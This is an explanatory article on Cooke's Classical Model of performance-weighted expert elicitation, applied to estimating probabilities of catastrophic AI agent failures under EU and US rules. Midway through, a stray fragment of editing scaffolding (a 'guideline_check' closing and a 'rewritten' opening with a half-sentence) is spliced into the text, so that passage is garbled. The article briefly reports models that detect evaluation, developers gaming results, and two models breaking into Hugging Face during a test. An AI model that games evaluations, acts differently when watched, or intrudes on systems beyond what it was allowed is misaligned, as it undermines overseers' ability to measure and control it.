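# Performance-weighted expert elicitation for estimating probabilities of AI system failures

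## Why AI risk estimates rest on expert judgement

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting experts to express their uncertainty about a quantity in numbers. Risk analysts use it when a decision depends on something nobody has been able to measure, such as the chance of a volcanic eruption next month or of a serious reactor accident. The experts usually disagree, so the analyst needs a rule for combining their answers, and the simplest is to average them. The best-known alternative is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. The analyst first asks the experts questions whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts do not. Experts who score better on these questions then get more weight in the combined estimate.

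AI developers and regulators now want probabilities for AI failures and misuse, but they have little data. One example is the probability that a deployed AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, with access to software or accounts) will cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident within the next twelve months. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses as a benchmark for catastrophic harm. The laws' other threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

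Incident records help little in estimating the probability of AI catastrophes because, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the catastrophes that AI risk models exist to anticipate have not happened. If catastrophes occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3λ). That chance is 5% at one catastrophe a year, so three years without one is evidence against a rate that high. But the chance is 86% at one every twenty years and 99.7% at one every thousand years, so three years of records are little help in distinguishing those two rates. The assumption of a constant rate is also unrealistic, because AI agents change from month to month.

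A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model completes, measures only what the model can do under test conditions. The probability of a failure also depends on how often people will give the agent a chance to do damage, whether someone will stop it in time and how much the damage would cost.

### Three kinds of input, and what each lacks

A risk model breaks a question like this into parts that are easier to estimate. For deliberate misuse, Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm along one route of attack as

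E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm when one does. P is itself a product, because an attacker has to get through several stages in turn. Small disagreements about the stages therefore grow: five stages at 80% each give a 33% chance of success, and five at 60% give 8%. Nor does expected harm settle the original question. An expected loss of $10 million a year could mean a 1% chance of a billion-dollar disaster, or a hundred losses of $100,000 each.

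Anterola and colleagues supplied their model's parameter values themselves. They label all of these values as priors for illustration, which a mature version of the model would replace with elicited estimates, incident data and audited measurements. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any numerical threshold.

Jackson and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They sort the available evidence into experimental data, historical data and expert judgement, and criticise all three.

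Experiments include benchmarks, simulated attacks and uplift studies, in which researchers measure how much better novices do at a harmful task with an AI model's help. Uplift is the increase in a harmful actor's success, frequency or damage that comes from using AI. Workshop participants worried that models now score near the top of many tests, that some models can tell when they are being evaluated, and that developers can game or under-report results. Even good test results have to be translated into estimates of real-world risk. For example, Anterola and colleagues' cyber model relies on a simulated corporate network that an AI agent attacks in 32 steps. They call it the best public proxy for the relevant capability but say it does not directly estimate how often real attacks succeed.

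Historical data at least concern real harm, but the totals depend heavily on who is counting. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses for 2024, while Anterola and colleagues adopt a global estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Part of the gap arises because the larger figure is worldwide and includes spending on defence. Attributing harm to AI is even harder. According to Jackson and colleagues, the common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. As attackers adopt AI in ways that outsiders cannot see, analysts will also lose the AI-free baseline they need to measure uplift.

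text's absence of any, so none needed fixing.
- Personification: The Act "required" reporting, which is the standard way to describe a law.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Some incidents become public only because a company chooses to disclose them. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, judges that the Act required this incident to be reported but that future ones may fall outside it.

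Expert judgement fills the gaps left by the other two sources. Jackson and colleagues treat the growing reliance on elicitation as partly a way to compensate for evaluations that do not measure what risk models need. Panels take time and money, and experts are prone to familiar mental biases. Few people know both a field such as cyberattack and the current state of AI, so some researchers are trying generalist forecasters or language models instead. More fundamentally, experts also need data, and according to the workshop paper they struggle to give informed judgements without it. Experts on an AI risk panel are therefore interpreting the same limited tests and incomplete records, and a larger panel would not have more evidence.

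Analysts cannot replace an expert panel with the method reactor engineers use, which is to list a plant's pumps and valves, look up how often each kind fails and combine the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that a neural network cannot be divided into components with known failure rates, that developers keep changing it, and that it may fail in ways no designer listed. The paper recommends estimating in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities. That seems sensible, but choosing a band still requires someone's judgement.

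### What the EU asks of developers

European regulators are asking for such estimates regardless. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. Independent experts prepared a voluntary code, published in July 2025, to help companies comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk and report the estimates to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on the market. This goes beyond what most companies have been doing, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes as comparing test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself.

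The requirement is loose, though. A signatory may submit a full probability distribution, a one-word score such as "moderate", or a table entry that reads "probability: unlikely". The methods must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", but the drafters prescribed no method of estimation. They list expert panels among the ways a company might gather information and don't specify who should sit on one, how to combine the answers, or whether anyone should test the panel.

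Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. The Future Society's policy memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) would let the AI Office decide, based on whether a method is feasible, proportionate to the risk and open to independent scrutiny. The lack of agreement already causes problems in biology, where evaluations are hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

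One provision of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* could support the use of experts whose accuracy has been tested. Signatories add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the uncertainties they are to consider include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can consider this only if someone has compared earlier assessments with what actually happened.

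The estimates now carry legal weight. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

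### Judgement as a probability distribution

Elicitation aims to obtain a probability distribution, which describes how likely the true value is to fall in any given range. A single estimate doesn't show how uncertain the expert is. Analysts usually ask for only a few quantiles, which are values that the expert thinks the truth will fall below with a stated probability, usually 5%, 50% and 95%. For example, an expert might give $20 million, $100 million and $900 million for the total loss that AI agents will cause banks next year. This means she thinks there is a 5% chance that the loss will be under $20 million, a 5% chance that it will be over $900 million, and an equal chance that it will be above or below $100 million.

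One such answer proves little, but a set of them can be checked. An expert is well calibrated if the true values fall between her quantiles as often as her probabilities imply. Over 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside her 5%-to-95% ranges. If nine do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a well-calibrated expert would miss nine or more of 20 independent questions less than once in ten thousand attempts. She was overconfident, meaning that her ranges were too narrow for what she knew.

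An expert needs to be informative as well as well calibrated. Someone who knows only how bank losses have varied in the past could quote that spread for every bank and be well calibrated, while telling the analyst nothing about any particular bank. Informativeness is the degree to which a distribution concentrates on a narrow range. It is easy to fake on its own, because an expert can score high just by setting the quantiles very close together, as Cooke and Goossens (2008) note in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*. The analyst therefore wants narrow ranges from people whose ranges also tend to contain the true value.

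To combine a panel, the usual tool is the linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' distributions:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

Here Fᵢ(x) is expert i's probability that the true value is x or less, and the weights add up to one. With equal weights, each of n experts gets 1/n. The pool averages probabilities, not quantiles, so if two equally weighted experts give ranges that do not overlap, the combined distribution puts half the probability on each range instead of concentrating it on a value in between that neither expert believes.

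The choice of weights can change the combined estimate a good deal, even when the experts' opinions stay the same. If three experts put the chance of the billion-dollar loss at 1%, 5% and 30%, equal weights give 12%. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give about 5%, and the same weights in reverse order give almost 20%.

These last figures are probabilities of a one-off event rather than frequencies of a repeated one. A frequency, such as the number of successful account takeovers per thousand attempts, has a true value that somebody can count later and compare with an expert's quantiles. The billion-dollar loss will either happen next year or not, and neither outcome can show that an expert who said 5% was wrong, because only a long run of such statements can do that.

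If events arrive independently at a known rate of λ a year, the probability of at least one within the year is 1 − e^(−λ), which is 9.5% for a rate of 0.1 and 95% for a rate of 3. An expert who is unsure of the rate has to average the probabilities for each possible rate, weighted by how likely she thinks that rate is. If she thinks 0.01 and 1 are equally likely, her probability of at least one event should be 32%. Putting the average rate into the formula would give 40%, which is too high.

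Cooke and Goossens describe how experts can sort events into probability bins, typically 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, or state quantiles for a quantity. All the studies they review used quantiles, so the method's record comes mainly from questions about quantities. Many of the questions people most want answered about AI concern single events, often with probabilities below the lowest bin.

### From reactor safety to the Classical Model

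Nuclear engineers faced a similar shortage of data in the 1970s. Jackson and colleagues describe the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale attempt to use fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophe in a complex engineered system. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, while an event tree works forwards from an initial failure through the safety systems that might stop it. The analysts assigned a probability to each small failure and combined these probabilities. Where operating records were insufficient, they relied on engineers' judgement, which raised the question of whose judgement to trust.

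Cooke published an early version of the Classical Model with Max Mendel and Wim Thijs in 1988, and set out the full method in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The name refers to classical hypothesis testing, because the analyst treats each expert's probabilities as a hypothesis and measures how well the known answers support it. Cooke and Goossens's 2008 review drew on 45 panels, which had elicited more than 67,000 distributions from 521 experts on subjects from nuclear accidents and volcanoes to banking.

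The case for weighting experts by performance depends partly on the panel's purpose. If the aim is a census of opinion in a field, the experts' test scores are irrelevant. If the aim is a political settlement, each interested group gets seats and the experts are weighted equally. Cooke and Goossens say this was why panels were equally weighted in joint European and American studies of reactor accidents. Cooke himself aims for what he calls rational consensus, in which the parties agree on a method before they see its result, and the method must include an empirical check on the experts.

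Such a check is possible only for some questions. Cooke and Goossens reserve the method for cases where relevant theories and measurements exist but the quantity itself cannot be measured directly. That rule excludes the speed of light, which physicists have already measured, and the wishes of a god, about which there is no expertise. It includes their example of how poisonous a substance is to humans when the available tests are on other species. Calibration questions, which have known answers, come from the related measurements. If no suitable calibration questions exist, Cooke and Goossens advise the analyst to give up on rational consensus and settle for one of the other aims.

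It is unclear whether AI catastrophe belongs in this middle ground. Test results, uplift studies and counts of smaller incidents provide plenty of related measurements, but people disagree about how much these reveal about a billion-dollar loss. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes to compare it with, yet the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes. Testing experts on questions with known answers avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require a catastrophe, but it assumes that skill on those questions carries over to questions nobody can answer yet. The case for weighting experts by tested performance therefore depends on whether it gives better estimates than simple averaging in the fields that have tried it, and whether it would do so for AI, where systems change faster than most panels can meet.

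## How the Classical Model scores and weights experts

The Classical Model gives each expert two scores, one for calibration and one for informativeness, and multiplies them to get the expert's weight. Suppose an analyst asks two experts, A and B, ten calibration questions about past failures of AI agents, such as how many of 10,000 logged tasks ended with an agent deleting a file it should have kept. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question, and the analyst compares these with the true answers.

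### Sorting the true answers into bins

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins: up to her 5% quantile, from there to her median (the 50% quantile), from the median to her 95% quantile, and above that. The probabilities of the four bins follow from the quantiles, so they are the same for every question and every expert:

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect about 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true answers in the four bins. A's counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1. B's are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true answers fell outside the ranges that B thought were 90% likely to contain them.

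In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) report that a well-calibrated expert has a 7% chance of giving ranges that miss the true answer on three or more of ten questions, and a 0.2% chance of missing on five or more. The Classical Model's test uses all four bins, so it also penalises experts whose medians are consistently too high or too low. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true answers would still score only about 0.001 if every answer were above her median.

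The test doesn't account for how far the true answer lies from an expert's quantiles. If an expert's 95% quantile for a loss is $900 million, a true loss of $901 million and one of $90 billion count as the same miss. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) explains that this keeps assumptions to a minimum, because the analyst doesn't have to guess the shape of the expert's distribution between and beyond the quantiles. Leaving out distance is a serious drawback for questions about catastrophes, where the size of a miss can matter more than the number of misses.

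### The calibration score

The analyst divides the counts by the number of questions, N, to get the observed shares s, and measures how far these are from p:

2N · I(s; p) = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

I(s; p) is the relative information of s with respect to p, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they move apart. (An empty bin contributes zero.)

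For A, each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069 and each inner bin 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The four terms add up to 0.044, and multiplying by 2N = 20 gives a statistic of about 0.89. For B, each outer bin contributes 0.538 and each inner bin −0.162, so the statistic is about 15.0.

If the true answers fall into the bins independently and with the stated probabilities, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. (There are four bins, but the fourth share follows from the other three.) The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable would be at least as large as the expert's statistic:

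C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N · I(s; p))

This is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from expectation if the expert's probabilities are right. A scores 0.83 and B 0.0018, so by this calculation a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as B about twice in a thousand attempts. The calculation assumes that the calibration questions are independent. Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that this is often implausible because many of the questions share a common cause.

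The score falls steeply as misses accumulate. These are the results for some possible sets of counts on ten questions:

| True answers outside the range | Bin counts | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 2 (expert A) | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 10.6 | 0.014 |
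| 6 (expert B) | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.0018 |

Two misses score better than one, although the expected number is one. With ten questions, the ideal count in each outer bin is 0.5, and the closest balanced result is one in each. A's 0.83 is therefore the highest possible score on ten questions. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) state that a perfect score of 1 requires at least 20 questions. They also warn that the statistic's real distribution is quite far from chi-squared with so few questions. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) propose an alternative accuracy test that uses an exact distribution.

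A high score on a short test is weak evidence that an expert is well calibrated. Expert A's ranges missed 20% of the true answers, twice the rate she claimed, but with only ten questions, chance could easily explain that. If she had missed in the same proportions over 100 questions, her score would have been 0.03. To compare scores from panels with different numbers of questions, the analyst therefore uses the smaller number in the formula for both, as *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) recommends.

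### The information score

To measure how concentrated an expert's distribution is, the analyst needs a range to compare it with. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval [L, U] that contains every expert's quantiles and, if known, the true answer. The analyst then extends it at both ends, usually by 10% of its width, to get the intrinsic range:

L* = L − 0.1 (U − L)  and  U* = U + 0.1 (U − L)

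Suppose the lowest quantile anyone gives for a bank's losses is $20 million, the highest is $900 million and the truth lies between them. The intrinsic range then runs from minus $68 million to $988 million. A negative loss makes no sense, so the analyst should cut the range at zero. For percentages, the analyst can set the range to 0–100.

The analyst next spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin: 5% between L* and her 5% quantile, 45% between there and her median, and so on. This is the distribution that adds least to what she said. Her information score for the question compares it with a uniform distribution over the whole intrinsic range:

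I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Here r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the intrinsic range's width that her four bins take up. An expert whose quantiles match those of the uniform distribution scores zero. Each expert's overall information score is the average of her scores on the calibration questions.

On a range of 0–100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Halving the distance between the outer quantiles, to give 40, 50 and 60, raises the score to about 1.15. Hanea and Nane give a less obvious example in which quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, although the outer quantiles are three times as far apart as 40 and 60. The score is just as high because that expert has put 45% of her probability between 15 and 17.

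An expert's information score depends partly on the analyst's choices and on the rest of the panel. One expert with extreme quantiles widens the intrinsic range and raises everyone else's information scores, so scores are not strictly comparable across panels. Hanea and Nane advise using a logarithmic scale when answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, though they acknowledge that this rule comes from experience rather than theory.

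### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores:

w ∝ C × I

Suppose A's information score is 1 and B's is 2, so B's ranges are typically about a third as wide as A's. A's product is 0.83 × 1 = 0.83, and B's is 0.0018 × 2 = 0.0036. Dividing each product by their sum gives A about 99.6% of the weight and B about 0.4%.

The analyst then uses these weights in the linear pool for the target questions. Suppose one target question concerns the rate at which a certain kind of agent fails, and the experts' distributions imply a 2% chance of failure within a year according to A and 20% according to B. With equal weights the combined probability is 11%. With performance weights it is

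0.996 × 2% + 0.004 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

A decision-maker who acts when the probability of failure reaches 5% would act on the first figure but not the second. The figures differ only because of how the experts answered ten questions about other quantities.

B's greater informativeness made almost no difference to her weight. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that information scores within a panel typically vary by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. The logarithm in the information formula explains much of this. Each time B halves her ranges, she adds only about 0.6 to her information score, whereas each extra miss can divide her calibration score by three, seven or more. With a calibration score of 0.0018, B would need an information score of about 460 to match A's weight, which would require halving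 her ranges more than 700 times.

Cooke designed the product this way so that experts could not make up for overconfidence by being more precise. Calibration therefore affects the weights much more than information does, and information mostly affects how weight is divided among experts with similar calibration scores.

Cooke and Goossens describe a real panel on Dutch office rents in which three portfolio managers and two risk analysts answered 16 calibration questions about published rent indices. One risk analyst had the highest information score, 1.54, but a calibration score of only 0.00006. The best-calibrated portfolio manager scored 0.33 for calibration and 0.86 for information. Multiplying the two scores gives that manager 66% of the weight, the next manager 33%, and the other three experts, including the analyst, just over 1% together.

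Weights are relative, so a high weight doesn't show that an expert is good. If one of two equally informative experts has a calibration score of 0.0001 and the other 0.0000001, the first gets 99.9% of the weight despite being badly calibrated. The standard software lets analysts reduce such differences by calculating scores as if there were fewer questions. Hanea and Nane advise against using this adjustment to set weights, and think equal weights are a much better choice when everyone on the panel is poorly calibrated.

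### The cut-off

The full formula includes a cut-off, α, below which an expert gets no weight:

w ∝ C × I if C ≥ α, and w = 0 if C < α

Cooke describes three ways to set the threshold α. The analyst can use a conventional value such as 0.05 or 0.01, set α low enough to include everyone, or choose the α that gives the combined distribution the best score. In the invented panel, a threshold of 0.05 would remove B and lower the combined estimate from 2.1% to 2%. In most real panels it would remove many people. Only 27% of the 530 experts whom Rongen and colleagues analysed scored above 0.05.

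Optimising works because the analyst can score a combined distribution for calibration and information in the same way as an expert, using its 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each calibration question. The analyst starts with the whole panel, computes the weights and scores the combined distribution. The analyst then repeatedly drops the expert with the lowest calibration score, recomputes the weights and scores the new combination, until only the best-calibrated expert is left. The final choice is the combination with the highest product of calibration and information scores.

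Cooke says that optimising typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. On the office-rent panel, the best-calibrated manager received all the weight. Cooke and Goossens found that combining this manager with the third-best-calibrated one would have scored higher, but the rule did not allow it because an expert can receive weight only if every better-calibrated expert does too.

Cooke and Goossens used real data to test letting a computer choose the weights that gave the best combined score, and found that those weights did not generally reflect how well individual experts had performed. Experts might also shade their answers to get the result they wanted. Cooke and Goossens therefore require weights that form a strictly proper scoring rule, under which an expert maximises her expected weight only by stating what she believes. Cooke proved that the product of the two scores has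 this property if it includes a cut-off above zero, but only in the limit of a large number of questions, so the proof does not guarantee the property with ten. Calleo also notes critics' objection that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule.

More familiar scoring rules are strictly proper for each forecast separately, but Cooke rejects them as a basis for weights. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke 2013) gives an example in which two forecasters state the chance of rain on 1,000 days, each using the probabilities 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% on 100 days each. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For the second, it never rains when she says 45% or less and always rains when she says 55% or more. A standard quadratic score favors the second forecaster, by 0.835 to 0.665, although many of her probabilities are far from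 the observed frequencies. She would also be more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because her forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. Cooke's objection applies when someone has to take the probabilities at face value, such as when multiplying them together in a risk model.

Experts with zero weight still have some influence, because their quantiles help to set the intrinsic range and analysts record their reasoning. Cooke says they are not rejected, because a smaller group has already captured what they had to offer. That seems to overstate what the optimisation shows, which is only that including them would not have raised the score on the calibration questions. They may still know something about the target questions that the remaining experts do not.

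### Global and item weights

The weights so far are global, meaning that each expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights use the expert's information score for the question at hand instead of her average:

wᵢ ∝ C × Iᵢ if C ≥ α, and wᵢ = 0 if C < α

Iᵢ is the expert's information score on question i. Her calibration score is the same for every question, since one answer is not enough to measure calibration. For a target question, the analyst combines her calibration score from the calibration questions with her information score on the target question.

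Item weights let experts defer to others on subjects they know less about. Suppose two experts have the same calibration score and the same average information score, so their global weights are equal. On a question about ransomware, the first widens her ranges and scores 0.5 for information, while the second, a specialist, scores 1.5. Item weights give the specialist 75% of the weight on that question. When calibration scores are far apart, the adjustment makes little difference. If A's information score fell to 0.5 on a question where B's was 2, A would still have 99% of the weight.

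Item weighting works only if experts widen their ranges when they know less, and overconfident people may not. Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that item weights do better as experts get more training in probabilities. Hanea and Nane found that item weights beat global weights on the combined score in about 41% of the completed panels they examined. Cooke and Goossens report that, in practice, analysts use global weights unless item weights perform markedly better.

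### A p-value used as a weight

Researchers normally use a p-value to make a yes-or-no decision. At the usual 5% threshold, a significance test would reject the hypothesis that B is well calibrated but would not reject it for A. Experts with scores of 0.06 and 0.83 would both pass, but the Classical Model would give the second about 14 times the weight of the first if they were equally informative. Experts with scores of 0.04 and 0.06 would get opposite results from the test but similar weights from the model, 40% and 60%. Cooke stresses that the model uses the terms of hypothesis testing without rejecting anybody.

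Differences between high p-values mean very little. Rongen and colleagues show that a perfectly calibrated expert's score is almost equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if there are enough questions. With ten questions, the average score is about 0.40. Two equally good experts could therefore score 0.8 and 0.2 by luck, and the first would get four times the second's weight.

Hanea and Nane construct a case in which two experts give identical 90% ranges for ten questions, but four of the first expert's medians are exactly right. The scoring rule puts a correct answer equal to the median in the lower bin, so her counts across the four bins are 1, 6, 2 and 1, and her calibration score is 0.39. The second expert's medians are less accurate, but her counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, and she scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that both experts are well calibrated and that the difference between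 their scores is not very meaningful. But Calleo points out that the weights depend on the scores' numerical values. With equal information scores, the second expert would get 68% of the weight.

Low scores are more meaningful, though scores based on ten questions can still be misleading. Cooke's 2013 simulations compared a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert got the higher calibration score in 14% of trials with ten questions and in 24% with five. Cooke notes that in real panels, removing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

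Cooke argues that a coarse test is good enough because experts on real panels usually differ a great deal, and that many more questions would overburden them. This is a reasonable case for giving B almost no weight, but a much weaker one for preferring an expert who scores 0.8 to one who scores 0.4. An optimised cut-off can give the higher scorer all of the weight even when the lead is that small.

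## Theory and simulation: when performance weights should help

Performance weights help when experts differ in skill and the calibration questions show who is better. If the experts are about equally good, the weights reflect luck on a handful of questions and do harm. The difference in skill needed is easiest to see with single estimates, so we consider those before whole distributions.

### Why averaging is hard to beat

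Suppose two experts estimate the same quantity. Each estimate contains an error that both experts share and an error of the expert's own. Let V be the variance of the shared error (its average squared size), and v₁ and v₂ the variances of the experts' own errors, which are independent of each other. If the first expert gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

V + w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂

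The weight that makes this smallest is

w* = v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

Any other weight adds (w − w*)² × (v₁ + v₂) to the variance. This is a special case of the formula for two forecasts in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023).

If the experts are equally good, the best weights are one half each, and averaging halves the variance that comes from their own errors. If v₁ is 1 and v₂ is 2, the best weights are two thirds and one third, which reduce that variance to 0.67. Equal weights give 0.75, so even knowing the experts' skill perfectly lowers the variance by only 11%. The reduction is much larger if v₂ is 9, because the best weights then give 0.9 and equal weights give 2.5.

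Analysts have to estimate the weights, and estimated weights can easily do worse than equal weights. When v₂ is twice v₁, equal weights are off from the best weights by one sixth, so estimated weights do better only if they typically miss by less than that. Two equally good experts could get weights of 80% and 20% by luck. The variance from their own errors would then be 0.68 times that of either expert alone, compared with 0.5 for a simple average. Giving all the weight to the better expert is worse than averaging unless the other expert's own errors have more than three times the variance of the better expert's.

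Economists call the repeated success of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis showed in 2009 that estimated weights can be further from the best weights than equal weights are, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) adds that the possible gain over equal weights is often too small to offset the estimation error. But *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (2022) shows that with enough data, estimating the weights has no first-order effect on accuracy. An analyst with ten calibration questions probably has too little data for this result to apply, though an economist with decades of monthly forecasts may have enough.

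Most of this theory concerns single estimates, but averaging whole distributions also widens the range. If one expert's 90% range is 10 to 20 and another's is 30 to 40, the range of their equally weighted pool runs from roughly 10 to 40. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that a linear pool of well-calibrated distributions is always too spread out. When experts are overconfident, the extra spread can offset their overly narrow ranges, so equal weights can produce a well-calibrated but wide distribution from badly calibrated experts. Performance weights therefore have the most to offer where they can narrow the pooled range while keeping the true value inside it. McAndrew and colleagues found no accepted theory of how best to combine expert predictions, and the studies they cite report only marginal gains from more advanced methods.

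### Errors that all the experts share

The shared variance V has no weight on it in the formula above, so changing the weights doesn't reduce it. Adding experts doesn't reduce it either. With n equally good experts, the variance of the average is V + v/n, which approaches V as the panel grows. If everyone on an AI panel relies on the same misleading test result, no set of weights will correct for it.

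The linear pool has a similar limit. It averages the experts' probabilities, so the true answer's percentile in the combined distribution is the weighted average of its percentiles in the experts' own distributions. Nane and Cooke list these percentiles for a 2018 panel on ice sheets, in which 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. On one question, the true answer fell at about the 95th percentile or higher for 18 of the experts, and at the 76th and 73rd for the other two. Equal weights put it at the 94th or 95th percentile, and even weights chosen with hindsight could have brought it no lower than the 73rd.

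Across the whole panel, differences between questions accounted for 55% of the variation in these percentiles, and differences between experts for less than 2%. Nane and Cooke found the same imbalance in other large panels. Some of it is unavoidable, since 20 perfectly calibrated experts with identical information would give identical answers and be surprised by the same questions. But the imbalance suggests that the choice of questions can matter more than the choice of experts, and it means that the experts' test results are far from independent.

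### Does the calibration score reward honesty?

Weights also depend on experts saying what they believe. Strictly proper scoring rules encourage this because any other answer lowers the forecaster's expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). A rule that simply awarded the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened would encourage exaggeration. Someone who believed that rain was 70% likely would expect a score of 0.58 for saying so and 0.70 for claiming to be certain of rain.

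Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asks whether the Classical Model gives experts a positive incentive to be honest about each quantity. The calibration score depends only on how many true values fall in each bin across all the questions, so in principle an expert can improve it by giving answers she does not believe. On 20 questions, she could give 18 ranges wide enough to be sure of containing the truth and two that were sure to miss it, one too high and one too low. If her medians for the 18 wide ranges were honest, her calibration score would average about 0.8, compared with roughly 0.5 for an honest and perfectly calibrated expert.

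The information score makes this trick less attractive. Doubling the width of every range lowers that score by about 0.6, and half of the 322 experts whose scores Hanea and Nane plotted had information scores below 1.47. For a typical expert, the loss would cancel most or all of the gain. To use the trick, an expert who could not tell calibration questions from target questions would also have to give false answers to the target questions.

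Defenders of the method reply that rewarding honesty on each question is a different aim from finding good probabilities. Nane and Cooke describe an expert who assigns a 50% chance of heads to each of 100 coin tosses. The usual proper scores give her the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although the second result would be reason to doubt her probabilities. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, likewise separates scoring individual answers from the aim of producing accurate and informative combinations of expert judgments.

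Cooke's alternative is a rule for average probabilities, which rewards an expert for stating how often she expects each outcome across a set of questions. The Classical Model's weights are strictly proper in this sense when the number of questions is large. This addresses part of the objection, but Clemen's question about individual answers remains open.

### Questions with a common driver

Calleo studied how related questions affect the calibration score. Analysts like to take calibration questions from the same source as the target questions to keep them relevant. The questions may then concern one indicator in several regions or years, or, for AI, several agents built on the same model. If an unexpected event pushes all the true answers up, they land in every expert's upper bins. The chi-squared calculation counts this as many separate failures, although the experts failed to foresee only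 one event.

Even an ideal expert can score badly on the calibration test. Suppose she knows exactly how a set of quantities varies and states the correct distribution for each, given what she has observed. Each true answer then has a 5% chance of exceeding her 95% quantile. But if one does, the others are more likely to as well, because they depend on the same factors she could not observe. An expert with better information has less of this shared uncertainty, so the test is hardest on well-calibrated people who know little.

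Calleo measures the problem with a design effect, δ, the factor by which dependence reduces the number of independent questions that the set is worth:

effective number of questions = N / δ

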